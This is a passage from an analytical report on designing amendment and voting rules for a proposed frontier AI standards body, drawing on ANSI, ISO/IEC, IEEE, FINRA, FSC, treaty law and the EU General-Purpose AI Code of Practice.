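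Scheduled reviews are a much weaker tool. An American National Standard normally expires five years after approval unless its developer has revised or reaffirmed it, though ANSI can extend this to at most ten years. ISO and IEC give each document a stability date, until which they expect it to stay unchanged. This date can be up to five years away for a first edition, and each later confirmation can add up to 12 years. Stability dates will replace the existing periodic reviews in May 2027. A committee may act before the stability date but is not required to.

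Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, said in ANSI's announcement that the INCITS standard would ensure frontier AI risk management "keeps pace with the technology itself". The review dates alone won't achieve this. INCITS would probably have to delegate its tests or use ANSI's option of continuous maintenance, under which a standard is always open for comment and a revision does not need the initial project notice. Even then, a substantive revision would need public comment and a vote.

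### Separating technical updates from changes of purpose

A standards body that delegates amendments to experts needs a boundary between the changes they may make and those that need the members' consent. A draft treaty on AI, published on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), sets this boundary in Article XIV. The technical secretariat, with a majority of the executive council, may change definitions and methods of implementation in seven named articles. Fundamentally revising an article's purpose or the voting procedures requires a formal amendment.

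The amendment route is far harder. A third of the member states must support considering a proposal, and it then fails if any state votes against it. In a shorter version, the executive council recommends a proposal, which passes unless a state rejects it within 90 days. Governments don't have to approve the proposal explicitly, but any of them can still veto it.

The separation makes sense because technical details go out of date quickly, and the people who understand them usually lack the authority to commit a government or a company. Members may also accept frequent updates more readily if they know that an update cannot change the body's mission. They agreed to that mission when they joined, so changing it amounts to making a new agreement.

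*Article XIV* seems to borrow its 90-day rule from the Chemical Weapons Convention, where an almost identical procedure covers only administrative and technical changes to the annexes. In 2019 the convention's members used that procedure to add Novichok nerve agents to its list of controlled chemicals. The addition took effect in June 2020, more than two years after the Novichok attack in Salisbury, England, that prompted it. Even a simplified procedure can be slow when a member government objects, as Russia did to the first proposal.

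The more serious difficulty in the draft treaty is deciding what counts as a technical change. If the executive council redefined which computer chips or training runs the treaty covers, it could extend the restrictions to thousands more companies without changing any article's stated purpose. *Article XIV* does not name anyone to decide whether a revision is "fundamental". Hassabis's proposal has a similar weakness, because its benchmark threshold looks like a technical detail but also determines who needs a review.

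A standards body could list the provisions that experts may change without a members' vote and limit how much they can change each one. For example, it could let them replace a benchmark but require a vote if the new benchmark would cover a developer that the old one didn't. Someone other than the experts would need to rule on disputed cases, because otherwise the experts would be setting the limits of their own authority.

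### Making rules easier to tighten than to loosen

Some people would go further and make a safety rule easier to strengthen than to weaken. They argue that a rule that is too lax could permit an irreversible catastrophe, whereas the committee can later correct one that is too strict and delays a product. Commercial pressure also tends to favour weaker rules, particularly when a competitor is about to release a model, and stricter requirements for loosening a rule give members time to resist that pressure.

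Congress barred the Department of Energy from amending efficiency standards for household appliances in a way that would let an appliance use more energy. In January 2001, the department raised the minimum efficiency rating for central air conditioners from 10 to 13. In 2002, under a new administration, it lowered the new minimum to 12. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Abraham* (2004), a federal appeals court held that the department could not do this, even though the higher standard had not yet taken effect, because the bar applied from the day the department published that standard.

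The rule worked in that case because efficiency is a single number, and a standard of 12 was clearly weaker than one of 13. AI safety rules are rarely so easy to compare. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, it loosened one obligation but added others. Keeping a test's details secret makes it harder for developers to train their models on the answers, but also harder for outsiders to check the test. And if a committee replaces a benchmark that every model passes with a harder one and sets a lower pass mark, comparing the pass marks won't show which test is stricter.

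The body could settle some disputes over whether a change loosens the standard by running the old and new tests on the same set of models. If a model that had failed the old test passed the new one, the change would count as a loosening for that model and would need the harder procedure. This comparison would not work for a test of a new danger or a change in who has to be tested. In those cases, the body could by default treat a change as a loosening if the independent members of its board say it is one. That rule would be crude but hard for companies to manipulate.

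Even a clearly worded rule on whether amendments may tighten or loosen a standard may leave room for argument. The Paris Agreement allows a country to adjust its emissions target at any time "with a view to enhancing its level of ambition". In 2017 American officials and lawyers disagreed over whether this prohibited a weaker target or only discouraged one. Drafters who want to prohibit loosening, or make it harder, should state this directly in the charter.

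The strongest objection to asymmetric rules, which make a standard harder to relax than to tighten, is that members will anticipate them. A company that might accept a strict test for a year may vote against it if it expects the test to be permanent. Early AI safety rules are also likely to contain errors, and a rule that makes evaluators test for a harmless behaviour may leave them less time to test for a dangerous one. Routine reporting formats do not need asymmetric rules, but some asymmetry still seems worthwhile for the few rules that guard against irreversible harm, provided that the body can correct a demonstrable technical error through the ordinary amendment process.

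Existing procedures often make a standard easier to weaken than to strengthen. An ANSI-accredited developer can withdraw its own American National Standard, or abandon a revision, without a vote of the committee that wrote it. INCITS would therefore need broad consensus to strengthen its frontier AI framework but could drop the framework on its own. Sunset clauses also favour loosening, since an obligation expires if nobody acts. A body that wanted its safety rules to last would have to rule out both unilateral withdrawal and automatic expiry in its charter.

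### Approval by an outside body

A standards body can also give an outsider the final say over its rule changes. FINRA, the model for Hassabis's proposal, normally cannot put a new rule into force until the SEC approves it. FINRA's board approves the text, usually after consulting the brokerage firms, and FINRA files it with the SEC. The SEC publishes the proposal and invites comments, typically for 21 days. It has 45 days from publication, which it can extend to 90, to approve the rule, reject it or begin a longer review that may last up to 240 days from publication. If the SEC misses its final deadline, the rule takes effect as though the SEC had approved it.

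The SEC must approve a proposed FINRA rule that is consistent with federal securities law, even if its commissioners would have written a different one. It can also add to, change or delete FINRA's rules on its own initiative, after notice and a chance for comment. SEC review gives an outvoted firm a second hearing before people who do not work for its competitors, and gives the public some protection against rules that every firm supports.

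Full review would be too slow for benchmarks updated every quarter, since the SEC can take eight months to review a contested rule change. FINRA can put fees, interpretations of existing rules and some uncontroversial changes into effect as soon as it files them, and the SEC then has 60 days to suspend them. An AI body could treat replacement benchmarks the same way and require advance approval only for changes to the threshold or to the consequences of failing.

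The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would have no government reviewer like the SEC, but it could submit to a private one. ANSI's Board of Standards Review examines standards with unresolved objections, mainly to check that the developer followed its procedures and tried to answer the objectors. The board must also reject any standard that is contrary to the public interest or contains unfair provisions. ANSI also audits the developers it accredits, and ANSI (2026) warned that they could lose accreditation if they did not certify by 9 March that they complied with its current rules.

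Accreditation would change who controls the Standards Authority's rules. ANSI does not let a standards developer restrict voting on a standard to members of a particular organisation. Under its usual criteria, no single interest group may hold more than a third of the seats on a committee that writes a safety standard. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would probably all count as producers, so they would have to share the committee with users, independent experts and others. That might make the standards more credible, but the three companies could no longer amend them on their own.

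## Supermajority thresholds and blocking minorities

Three companies plan to found the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. If each had one vote and the charter required two thirds to change a rule, any two could outvote the third. If it required three quarters, all three would have to agree, so each would hold a veto. Founders of a small body should therefore work out how many votes each threshold would require before they choose one.

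### Votes to pass and votes to block

If a body has n members with one vote each, and a proposal needs the support of at least a share q of them, it needs k = ⌈qn⌉ votes, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Any n − k + 1 members can block the proposal, because fewer than k members are then left to support it.

| Members | Two thirds: votes to pass | Two thirds: votes to block | Three quarters: votes to pass | Three quarters: votes to block |
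|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 10 | 7 | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| 20 | 14 | 7 | 15 | 6 |

In a body of three or six members, a two-thirds rule is no stricter than a simple majority, since both require two votes out of three, or four out of six. A three-quarters rule can require more than 75% of the votes because the number is rounded up. Three quarters of six is 4.5, so a proposal needs five votes, or 83%. With only the three founders as members, the same rule requires all three votes, so any one of them can block a proposal. If a fourth company joined, a proposal would still need three votes, but no company could block it alone.

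Small differences in wording can also change the number of votes required. "More than two thirds" requires all three votes in a three-member body and five in a six-member body, one more in each case than "at least two thirds" requires. Rounding two thirds up to 67% has the same effect, because two of three and four of six are both about 66.7%.

A supermajority requirement can also undo the effect of an independent majority. Hassabis envisaged a body with such a majority. On a board with six independent members and five from industry, the independents could pass a rule by simple majority without any industry votes. Under a two-thirds threshold they would need eight votes, including two from industry, and any four industry members could block them.

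### The base of the percentage

A charter also has to specify whether the threshold is a share of all members, of members present or of votes cast. Suppose six of a body's ten members vote, four of them in favour. Those four are two thirds of the votes cast but 40% of the membership. A rule requiring two thirds of all members would need seven votes in favour.

A quorum, the minimum number of members who must take part, limits how small the deciding group can become, but the limit is weaker if abstentions count towards the quorum. In an example consensus test that ANSI gives standards developers, a majority of the committee must cast a vote, counting abstentions, and two thirds of those voting must approve, not counting abstentions. Under this test, a ten-member committee could approve a standard by two votes to one if six members returned ballots and three of them abstained.

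Quorums can also encourage opponents to stay away. For example, a body of 100 members might require more than half to take part and two thirds of those voting to approve. If 45 members vote for a proposal and 20 vote against, it passes with 69%. But if the 20 opponents stay away, only 45 members take part, which is too few for the body to make a decision.

ISO and IEC require a country that joins a committee as a participating member to vote on its drafts, though it may abstain. A member that fails to vote receives a reminder, and if it does not respond satisfactorily within four weeks, it becomes an observer. It must then wait 12 months before it can ask to become a participating member again.

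### How existing bodies count

Established bodies differ in what they count a voting percentage from as much as in the percentage they require. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers writes standards through its Standards Association (IEEE SA), whose voting rules are in the *Standards Board Operations Manual*. The Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source software projects, offers a template charter that its AI projects can adapt. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which runs a voluntary certification scheme for forests and wood products, sets out its general assembly's voting rules in *Voting at the GA 2025*.

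| Body | Support needed | Base | Turnout rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC, enquiry and final drafts | Two thirds of participating members, and no more than a quarter of all countries against | Votes cast, without abstentions | No quorum, but participating members must vote or abstain |
| ANSI, example test | Two thirds | Votes cast, without abstentions | A majority of the committee, counting abstentions |
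| IEEE SA, standards ballots | 75% | Approvals plus objections with comments | 75% must return ballots, and fewer than 30% of those may be abstentions |
| Linux Foundation template, charter amendments | Two thirds | The whole technical steering committee | None needed |
| FSC, general assembly motions | Two thirds overall and a simple majority in each chamber | Votes cast, without abstentions | More than half of the voting power in each chamber |

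ANSI's test is only an example, and standards developers may ask ANSI to approve a different one. ANSI (2026) confirmed in February that its 2025 rules remain in effect unchanged.

The ISO and IEC rule is stricter than a simple two-thirds requirement. Every national body may vote on a draft. To pass, it needs two thirds of the votes cast by the committee's participating members, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against it. If 30 participating members vote 20 to 10 in favour and no other country votes, the draft has exactly two thirds but fails because a third of all votes are against it. The threshold is therefore three quarters when only participating members vote. Other countries can also defeat a draft that the participating members support unanimously. If 24 participating members voted for a draft and nine other countries voted against, it would fail because 27% of the votes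 would be negative.

Microsoft's Office Open XML document format failed both approval tests in September 2007, with only 53% of participating members' votes in favour and 26% of all votes against. After revisions, it passed in 2008 with 75% of participating members' votes in favour and 14% of all votes against.

According to the Japanese Standards Association (JSA), ISO's technical management board clarified in 2026 how votes are counted when several committees write a standard together, as they might for the security of AI systems. Only the lead committee's participating members count towards the two-thirds majority. Those of the other committees count only when ISO calculates the share of votes against. A country that wants full influence over such a standard therefore has to join the lead committee.

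Abstentions can allow an IEEE standard to pass with approval from less than half of the voting group. In a group of 20, at least 15 must return ballots. If four of those 15 abstain, 11 votes count, and nine approvals, or 45% of the group, are enough to pass the standard. If a fifth member abstains, a third of the returned ballots are abstentions and the ballot is invalid.

ISO/IEC and IEEE both exclude negative votes submitted without reasons from the count, so opponents must explain their objections before they can block a proposal. This seems sensible, but it gives some power to whoever judges the reasons. At IEEE, the group that handles comments can rule all of an objector's comments out of scope, and the vote may then no longer count in the approval calculation. The group must explain the ruling to the objector and to the committee that reviews the ballot.

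The 75% threshold also weakens IEEE's limit on interest groups. Like ANSI's usual criteria for safety standards, IEEE SA's rules prevent any single interest category, such as producers, from making up more than a third of the voters. A category of that size cannot block a standard alone under a two-thirds rule if everyone votes, but it can under a 75% rule. In a group of 20, for example, six producers would be within the limit and could block a standard by voting together. A standards body that wants to cap an industry's seats and also deny it a veto has to choose the cap and the threshold together.

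The Linux Foundation's template makes ordinary decisions much easier to pass than charter amendments. Half of the steering committee makes a quorum, and a majority of those attending decides. On a committee of ten, five members could meet and three could settle a technical question, but an amendment would need seven votes. Because ordinary decisions need a majority of everyone attending, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

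### Chambers and weighted votes

FSC divides its members into economic, social and environmental chambers. Its statutes commit it to valuing these three aspects of forestry equally, so the chambers have equal weight in the overall count, and each can also block a motion. If two chambers supported a motion unanimously and the economic chamber split evenly, the motion would fail with 83% of the total vote. Half of one chamber, a sixth of the total vote, is therefore enough to block a motion. Opposition spread evenly across the chambers would need more than a third of the total vote to do so.

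In 2025 FSC members proposed a fourth chamber, for Indigenous peoples (FSC, *Motions Outcomes*). A proposed procedural change, set out in FSC's *Amendments to Section 5.2 of the Rules of Procedure* (2025), would have barred new motions during the assembly week, except that one. If a fourth chamber had the same weight and powers as the others, half of a chamber would hold only an eighth of the total vote, and the new veto, like any other, would make change harder for the other groups.

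The campaign group Earthsight claims in *Key changes blocked by industry at “make or break” FSC meeting* that the wood industry exploits this system by organising to veto the most important rule changes. But one of its main examples is a change that passed, the 2022 assembly's reversal of FSC's policy on companies that had converted forests to timber plantations. Under FSC's voting rules, industry could not have passed that motion without majorities in the social and environmental chambers. Chambers protect each group from being outvoted by the others, but they cannot stop a group's own representatives from agreeing to a weaker rule.

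Proxy votes can also concentrate power within a chamber. Under the assembly protocol in FSC (2019), one member could carry the votes of up to five organisations and an unlimited number of individuals. ISO and IEC prohibit proxies in committee votes.

An AI standards body could put developers in one chamber, business customers in another, and independent experts and civil society groups in a third. If a motion needed a simple majority in each, the developers together would keep a veto but a single developer would not. With three companies in the developers' chamber, any two could approve a change on the chamber's behalf.

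Some bodies instead give larger members more votes, often because they pay more of the costs. But a member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its power. Suppose four companies have 40, 30, 20 and 10 votes, and a proposal needs two thirds, which is 67 votes. The company with 40 votes can block anything, because the others have only 60 between them. The companies with 20 and 10 votes have equal influence, because the largest company needs both of them when the company with 30 votes opposes a proposal and neither when that company supports it.

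The United States can block any amendment to the International Monetary Fund's articles by itself, because an amendment needs 85% of the voting power and the United States holds about 16.5%. The European Union limits the blocking power of its largest members. When its ministers vote by qualified majority, at least four countries must oppose a proposal to block it, so the three most populous countries cannot do so alone. An AI standards body that weighted votes by dues or computing power could similarly require at least two companies to block an amendment.

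### Admitting new members

Admitting members can raise the number of votes needed to pass or block a proposal, even if the threshold stays the same. If the three founders of the Standards Authority always voted together, they could block a proposal in a body of up to eight members under a two-thirds rule, or up to 11 under a three-quarters rule. In a larger body, they would need at least one ally. They may therefore hesitate to admit other developers, whatever they think of those developers' safety records.

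A majority could also use admission to get around a blocking minority. In a body of six with a three-quarters rule, an amendment needs five votes, so two members can block it. If a simple majority can admit new members, the other four can bring in three allies. An amendment then needs seven of nine votes, which the four and their allies have.

In the American *Allied Tube* case, a manufacturer recruited new members to vote down a rival product. Similarly, several countries became participating members of the responsible committee shortly before the first vote on Office Open XML. IEEE guards against late recruitment by closing its list of voters when a ballot begins. A standards body with few members would probably need a longer gap between joining and voting on a charter amendment, such as six months. It should also require the same supermajority to admit members as to pass the amendments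 that their admission could affect.

### What theory says about the choice of threshold

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock described the basic trade-off in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They imagined a person choosing a voting rule before knowing what the votes would be about. Requiring more votes reduces that person's expected loss from being outvoted, which disappears under unanimity. But it also increases the time and effort needed to reach a decision, which rise steeply near unanimity because each holdout can then demand a concession. If E(k) is the expected loss from being outvoted under a rule that requires k votes, and D(k) is the time and effort of deciding, the best rule minimises E(k) + D(k). This means raising k until one more required vote would add more to D than it takes off E.

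On this view, a simple majority has no special status, and a group should use higher thresholds for decisions that could badly hurt outvoted members. The argument assumes that people don't know which side they will be on and that everyone affected has a vote. Neither assumption fits frontier AI well. A developer usually knows whether it is ahead of its rivals and which rules would slow it down. The public, which would suffer most from a catastrophe, is not a member. Companies that consider only the effects on themselves will tend to make strict rules too hard to adopt and too easy to loosen, because they ignore the risk to the public while adoption is delayed and after the rules are loosened.

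*Choosing How to Choose* (Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson, 2004) examines whether a group would vote to replace its own voting rule. In the model, each member knows only how likely it is to favour a change to the status quo. Members who expect to oppose most changes prefer a high threshold, and those who expect to support most changes prefer a low one. A rule is self-stable if no other rule would defeat it in a vote held under the existing rule.

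Suppose three developers decide by majority vote, and two of them expect to dislike most new safety requirements. Those two can vote to require unanimity from then on, and after that only a unanimous vote can restore majority rule. Barberà and Jackson found that some groups have no self-stable rule, meaning one that would survive a vote held under its own threshold. However, a group can always find a stable arrangement if it uses one threshold for ordinary decisions and another for changing that threshold. The simplest case is to require unanimity for changing the threshold, because the threshold then lasts as long as one member thinks it is the best available.

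The model assumes that members' preferences are settled when they choose the rule and that nobody leaves. A developer that took the lead or fell behind could come to view change differently within months, so a charter that was stable when signed might not stay stable. The general lesson still applies: even a charter that everyone likes today needs a separate rule for changing its thresholds.

Giovanni Maggi and Massimo Morelli considered what happens when nobody can enforce the result of a vote. In *Self-Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (2006), an outvoted member complies only if it values future cooperation more than the immediate gain from ignoring the decision. In simplified form, it complies if

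L ≤ B × δ / (1 − δ),

where L is the one-time cost of complying, B is the member's average gain in each later period from keeping the cooperation going, and δ is the weight, between 0 and 1, that it gives to the next period relative to the present one. If complying costs ten times as much as the gain from one period of cooperation, δ must be at least 10/11, or about 0.91. When members care enough about the future, the body can use the majority rule it would choose if someone could enforce it. When they don't, unanimity works better, because it never asks a member to do something it voted against.

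This theory describes a voluntary AI body better than the other two. Mueller and Yoo point out that market forces are the main reason companies adopt voluntary standards. Those forces are strong when a standard makes products work together, since a company that ignores it loses compatibility. Roberts and Ziosi contrast such standards with safety standards, which usually need regulatory, reputational or commercial incentives. A developer that loses a vote on safety may gain by ignoring the result. And if it believes the next two years will decide who dominates the industry, it will give little weight to cooperation after that.

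But Maggi and Morelli's model also assumes that joint action works only if every member takes part. That is plausible for a coordinated slowdown, which could fail if one leading developer carried on, but not for most testing standards. If five of six companies test their models for dangerous capabilities, the public is safer than if none do. Unanimity is therefore easier to justify for a slowdown than for a testing requirement.

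### High thresholds or low ones

A high threshold makes promises more stable. A company may spend heavily on safeguards, or delay a profitable model, if it trusts that its competitors cannot vote the requirement away a few months later. Customers and governments can also rely more on a standard that a temporary coalition cannot change. In a body of six with a three-quarters rule, any two careful members can prevent the others from weakening the standard.

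The same two votes could belong to the least careful members. A high threshold protects whatever rules are already in place, so an organisation that starts with modest standards would have trouble improving them. This is a serious problem for AI, because early standards are likely to be weak and incomplete. Under unanimity, a developer with poor safeguards could join mainly to keep the requirements low, while still claiming the credit of membership.

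Some evidence suggests that thresholds matter less in practice than this argument implies. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members include governments and conservation groups, considered raising its requirement for motions to two thirds. IUCN (2021) checked earlier votes and found that all 186 motions adopted at its 2012 congress and all 20 adopted during its 2016 congress would have passed under the higher threshold. Only a few amendments and two procedural motions would have failed. However, the people who wrote those motions usually had time to build support, and most of the resulting resolutions imposed no direct costs on members. A vote to delay a competitor's product would probably be much closer.

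The threshold should therefore depend on the type of decision. A simple majority would be enough to replace an outdated test with an equivalent one. It would also suit most new safety requirements, because the public stays exposed if the vote to add one fails. Loosening a requirement that guards against irreversible harm could require a three-quarters majority. In a body of six, four members could strengthen such a requirement, but five would have to agree to weaken it.

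### Protecting the amendment clause

A supermajority threshold gives little protection if a smaller majority can change it. Suppose a body's charter requires three-quarters of its ten members, or eight votes, to weaken a safety rule, but only six votes to amend the charter. Six members, a simple majority, can amend the charter to lower the requirement to six votes and then weaken the rule.

To prevent this, the charter should make its amendment clause at least as hard to change as the most protected rule it covers. The same threshold also needs to apply to changes in the quorum, voting weights, admission rules and the definition of an independent member, since any of these can alter the outcome of a vote without changing the stated percentage. For instance, a motion at FSC's 2025 assembly proposed adjusting the voting percentages of individual and organisational members.

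IUCN requires a larger majority to change its statutes than to pass ordinary motions. An amendment needs two thirds of the votes cast in each of two groups, one made up of governments and public agencies and the other mainly of non-governmental and Indigenous peoples' organisations, so neither group can rewrite the other's rights by outvoting it (IUCN, 2025).

Standards organisations more often give the decision to another group. Both the ISO and IEC technical management boards must approve changes to the two organisations' shared procedure. At IEEE, a procedures committee reviews changes to the Standards Board's bylaws and operations manual and recommends them to the board. A working group about to lose a ballot therefore cannot lower the 75% threshold itself. IEEE SA's *ProCom meeting minutes* (2026) show the committee following this process for rules on company participation. Under the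 Linux Foundation's template, the foundation's legal entity for projects must approve a charter amendment even after two thirds of the steering committee has voted for it.

A clause can also be too hard to change. Under the Articles of Confederation, the first constitution of the United States, every state had to approve an amendment. In 1782 Rhode Island alone refused an import duty that Congress needed to pay its debts, and the plan failed. Five years later the delegates who drafted a new constitution bypassed the unanimity rule by having their text take effect once nine of the 13 states had ratified it. Members of a voluntary AI body could abandon an unworkable charter even more easily, by founding another organisation.

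The Standards Authority's three founding companies could require two of the three companies and a majority of independent board members to approve any change to the amendment clause. This would prevent any two companies from changing the clause on their own without giving each company a veto. It would work only if the companies could not appoint and remove the independent members at will, so the clause would also have to protect the rules for choosing them.

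## Opt-outs for members who reject a change

A company that can opt out of a rule has less reason to vote to block it. But the rule then covers fewer companies, and may not cover the ones that most need it.

People use the word "opt-out" for at least five devices, which leave the dissenting member with very different obligations.

| Device | What the dissenter must do | What still binds it |
|---|---|---|
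| Signing only some chapters | Choose which chapters to accept | Every chapter it signed |
| Refusing one amendment | Withhold its acceptance, or object by a deadline | The old text |
| Declaring a difference | Notify the body of how its practice departs from the standard | The rest of the standard |
| Complying or explaining | Publish a reason for each departure | The duty to give reasons, and every provision it has not explained away |
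| Taking extra time | Obtain or rely on a later deadline | The whole rule, once the time is up |

### Signing part of the EU Code of Practice

The main example in AI is the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. The code is a voluntary way for companies that provide general-purpose AI models to show that they meet the duties the EU's AI Act already imposes on them.

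The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has three chapters, which providers can sign separately. The Transparency and Copyright chapters are for all providers and correspond to Article 53 of the EU AI Act. The Safety and Security chapter corresponds to Article 55, which covers only models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the dangers of the most advanced models.

In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission listed 21 signatories as of September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Some of the smaller companies may have signed only two chapters, because the Safety and Security chapter is optional for providers that neither have nor plan a model with systemic risk. The Commission listed xAI separately, as a signatory of only the Safety and Security chapter. xAI had complained that the copyright provisions went too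 far.

Meta did not sign any part of the code. It announced its refusal on 18 July 2025, according to UGGC Avocats' *AI Act*, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond what the Act required. A year later Meta joined a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, according to Bug's *I Meta prihvaća nova europska pravila za označavanje AI generiranih slika*. It therefore did not object to EU codes in general.

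If the Commission had insisted on all three chapters, xAI might have followed Meta and signed none. Letting companies sign chapters separately kept xAI in the safety chapter, which matters most for catastrophic risk, and did little damage because a copyright policy and a safety test don't depend on each other. Splitting the safety chapter would be riskier, because a company could then promise to test its models but not to act on the results. The Commission describes opt-outs from whole chapters but mentions none from single measures.

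### What refusing the code costs

A provider that refuses the code, or one chapter of it, must still obey the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it must report its own measures to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, and explain how they satisfy the law. The FAQ suggests a gap analysis, which compares the provider's measures with those in the code. A non-signatory such as Meta could therefore end up studying the code as closely as signatories do. Non-signatories may also receive more requests for information and model access, because the AI Office knows less about how they work.

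The Act reserves the presumption of compliance for companies that follow formal European standards. UGGC Avocats therefore overstates the benefit of signing the code when it describes it as a presumption of compliance. Until such a standard exists, a provider may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, but it has to follow the code as well as sign it. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The Act does require the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine, which can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

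There is little enforcement to judge by, since the Commission's powers over these providers began only on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, infers from them that the AI Office expects a provider to have signed the code or complied with its three chapters another way. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set of requests went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. Those companies seem to have attracted attention because they had done neither, regardless of whether they had signed the code.

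Companies that signed the code have faced questions too. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, for more details about recent safety incidents. The Commission hasn't named everyone it contacted, so outsiders can't yet tell whether companies that refused the code face more routine scrutiny than those that signed.

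Bertuzzi also noted that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The accusation has some merit, because companies that refuse face more paperwork and probably more inspections. But the underlying duties come from the Act, and Meta has refused to sign the code and can still offer its models in Europe. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would have no such law behind it, so a company that opted out of one of its chapters might have no obligations on that subject.

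### When the code changes

The AI Office will review the code at least every two years, so the first review is due by about July 2027. It can propose updates when the technology or the risks change, or when experience with the Act suggests them. It will then invite the signatories to sign the new text. A company that does nothing has not accepted the update, and any signatory may withdraw its signature at any time.

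The European Commission has not explained whether a company that declines an update can keep relying on the version it signed. The answer probably depends on whether the Commission still considers that version adequate. In 2026 the European Union amended the AI Act so that the Commission makes this assessment, "taking utmost account" of the opinion of the AI Board, which represents the member states. If the Commission accepted only the updated code, a company could refuse the update but would gain little by doing so. Signatories also couldn't preserve a weak code by refusing together, because the Act lets the Commission write common rules itself if it finds a code inadequate.

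A right to refuse amendments also doesn't cover changes in how a code is interpreted. The AI Office chairs a taskforce of signatories that helps them apply the code consistently. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that at the taskforce's meeting on 17 July 2026, the AI Office explained that monitoring a model after release can include analysing how people actually use it. The AI Office also said that developers may use "marginal risk" clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strong evidence. These clauses generally let a developer consider only the danger its model adds to what other models already pose. OpenAI's exception for a competitor's risky release rests on similar reasoning. The AI Office restricted the use of marginal risk clauses without amending the code, so the companies had nothing new to sign or refuse.

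The European Commission's public list also makes departures hard to follow. It included a company called Accexible in April 2026 but no longer did by September. The list gives no reason for the removal, and the company may have withdrawn its signature, stopped offering a model or been listed by mistake. A dated note beside each removal could explain why it happened.

### Refusing an amendment

The EU's practice of asking for a new signature resembles the default rule for treaties. Under Article 40 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), an amendment does not bind an existing party that has not accepted it, unless the treaty provides otherwise. If countries A, B and C have a treaty and only A and B accept an amendment, A and B follow the new text with each other and the old text with C. A country that joins later is bound by the new text, and by the old text in its dealings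 with C, unless it states otherwise.

Letting members opt out of a change works well enough for promises between pairs of countries, such as extradition. But a developer can't apply a safety standard's new test to its model for one fellow member and the old test for another, so the body would have two groups of companies following two editions. Auditors and customers would need to know which edition each company had accepted. After several amendments, almost every member might have a different set of rules.

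Article 40 governs treaties between states, but contracts between companies have a similar default, since one party usually can't change the terms without the other's consent. Members can agree in advance to a different procedure, for example by adopting a charter that lets a majority amend the rules.

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, combines the two approaches. The parties can agree to deeper or faster cuts in a chemical the treaty already controls by making an "adjustment". A party must circulate its proposal at least six months before the meeting. If the parties try and fail to reach consensus, a supermajority can decide. The adjustment needs no ratification and normally takes effect six months after official notice of the decision. It binds every party already subject to the controls on that chemical, including any that voted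 against it.

In 2007 the parties to the Montreal Protocol used an adjustment to bring forward the phase-out of refrigerants called HCFCs in developing countries from 2040 to 2030, apart from a small allowance for servicing old equipment. Adding a new group of chemicals requires an amendment, which binds only the governments that ratify it. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 added HFCs, which do little harm to the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. It took effect in January 2019, but the United States did not ratify it until 2022. Until then, the United States remained a party to the protocol but had no treaty duty to cut HFCs.

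Governments could accept binding adjustments under the Montreal Protocol because they knew which chemicals a vote could affect. An AI standards body could do something similar by letting a vote raise the pass mark for a danger that its tests already cover, but asking for each member's consent before adding a new danger. In practice, though, the parties to the protocol have adopted their adjustments by consensus, so there is no evidence of how an outvoted government would behave. Asking for each member's consent may also be the wrong approach to a new AI danger, because a delay of several years could leave the least careful developer exempt for several generations of models.

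### Declaring a difference

A government can depart from an international aviation standard without permission, but it must notify the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets the standards. Under Article 38 of the Convention on International Civil Aviation (1944), known as the Chicago Convention, a state must notify ICAO immediately if it finds it impracticable to follow a standard or thinks it necessary to have a different rule. When ICAO amends a standard, a state that will not change its own rules to match has 60 days from adoption to give notice or describe what it plans to do. ICAO's council must then inform all other states.

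Other articles discourage departures by letting a government make exceptions at home but not impose them on its neighbours or on shared airspace. If an aircraft fell short of an international airworthiness standard when it was certified, its certificate must list every shortfall, and it may fly into another country only with that country's permission. Over the high seas, where no country's own rules apply, Article 12 makes the international rules of the air binding on everyone.

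A frontier developer could similarly have 60 days to declare that it would not run a new test. The standards body would publish the declaration, and customers and governments could decide whether to use the model anyway. However, AI has no equivalent of domestic airspace, because a model released in one country may help someone cause harm in another. Declared differences therefore suit tests of ordinary reliability better than tests of dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can help someone make biological weapons.

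The system also depends on honest and complete notices. Many governments have failed to report their differences, and ICAO has had to audit national safety systems, which it began doing worldwide in 1999. Europe has a similar problem with AI. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers warned that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about things like computing power and test results. A body that only collected notices would penalise only the developers that admitted gaps, since it would miss any that went unreported.

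### Explaining a departure or taking longer

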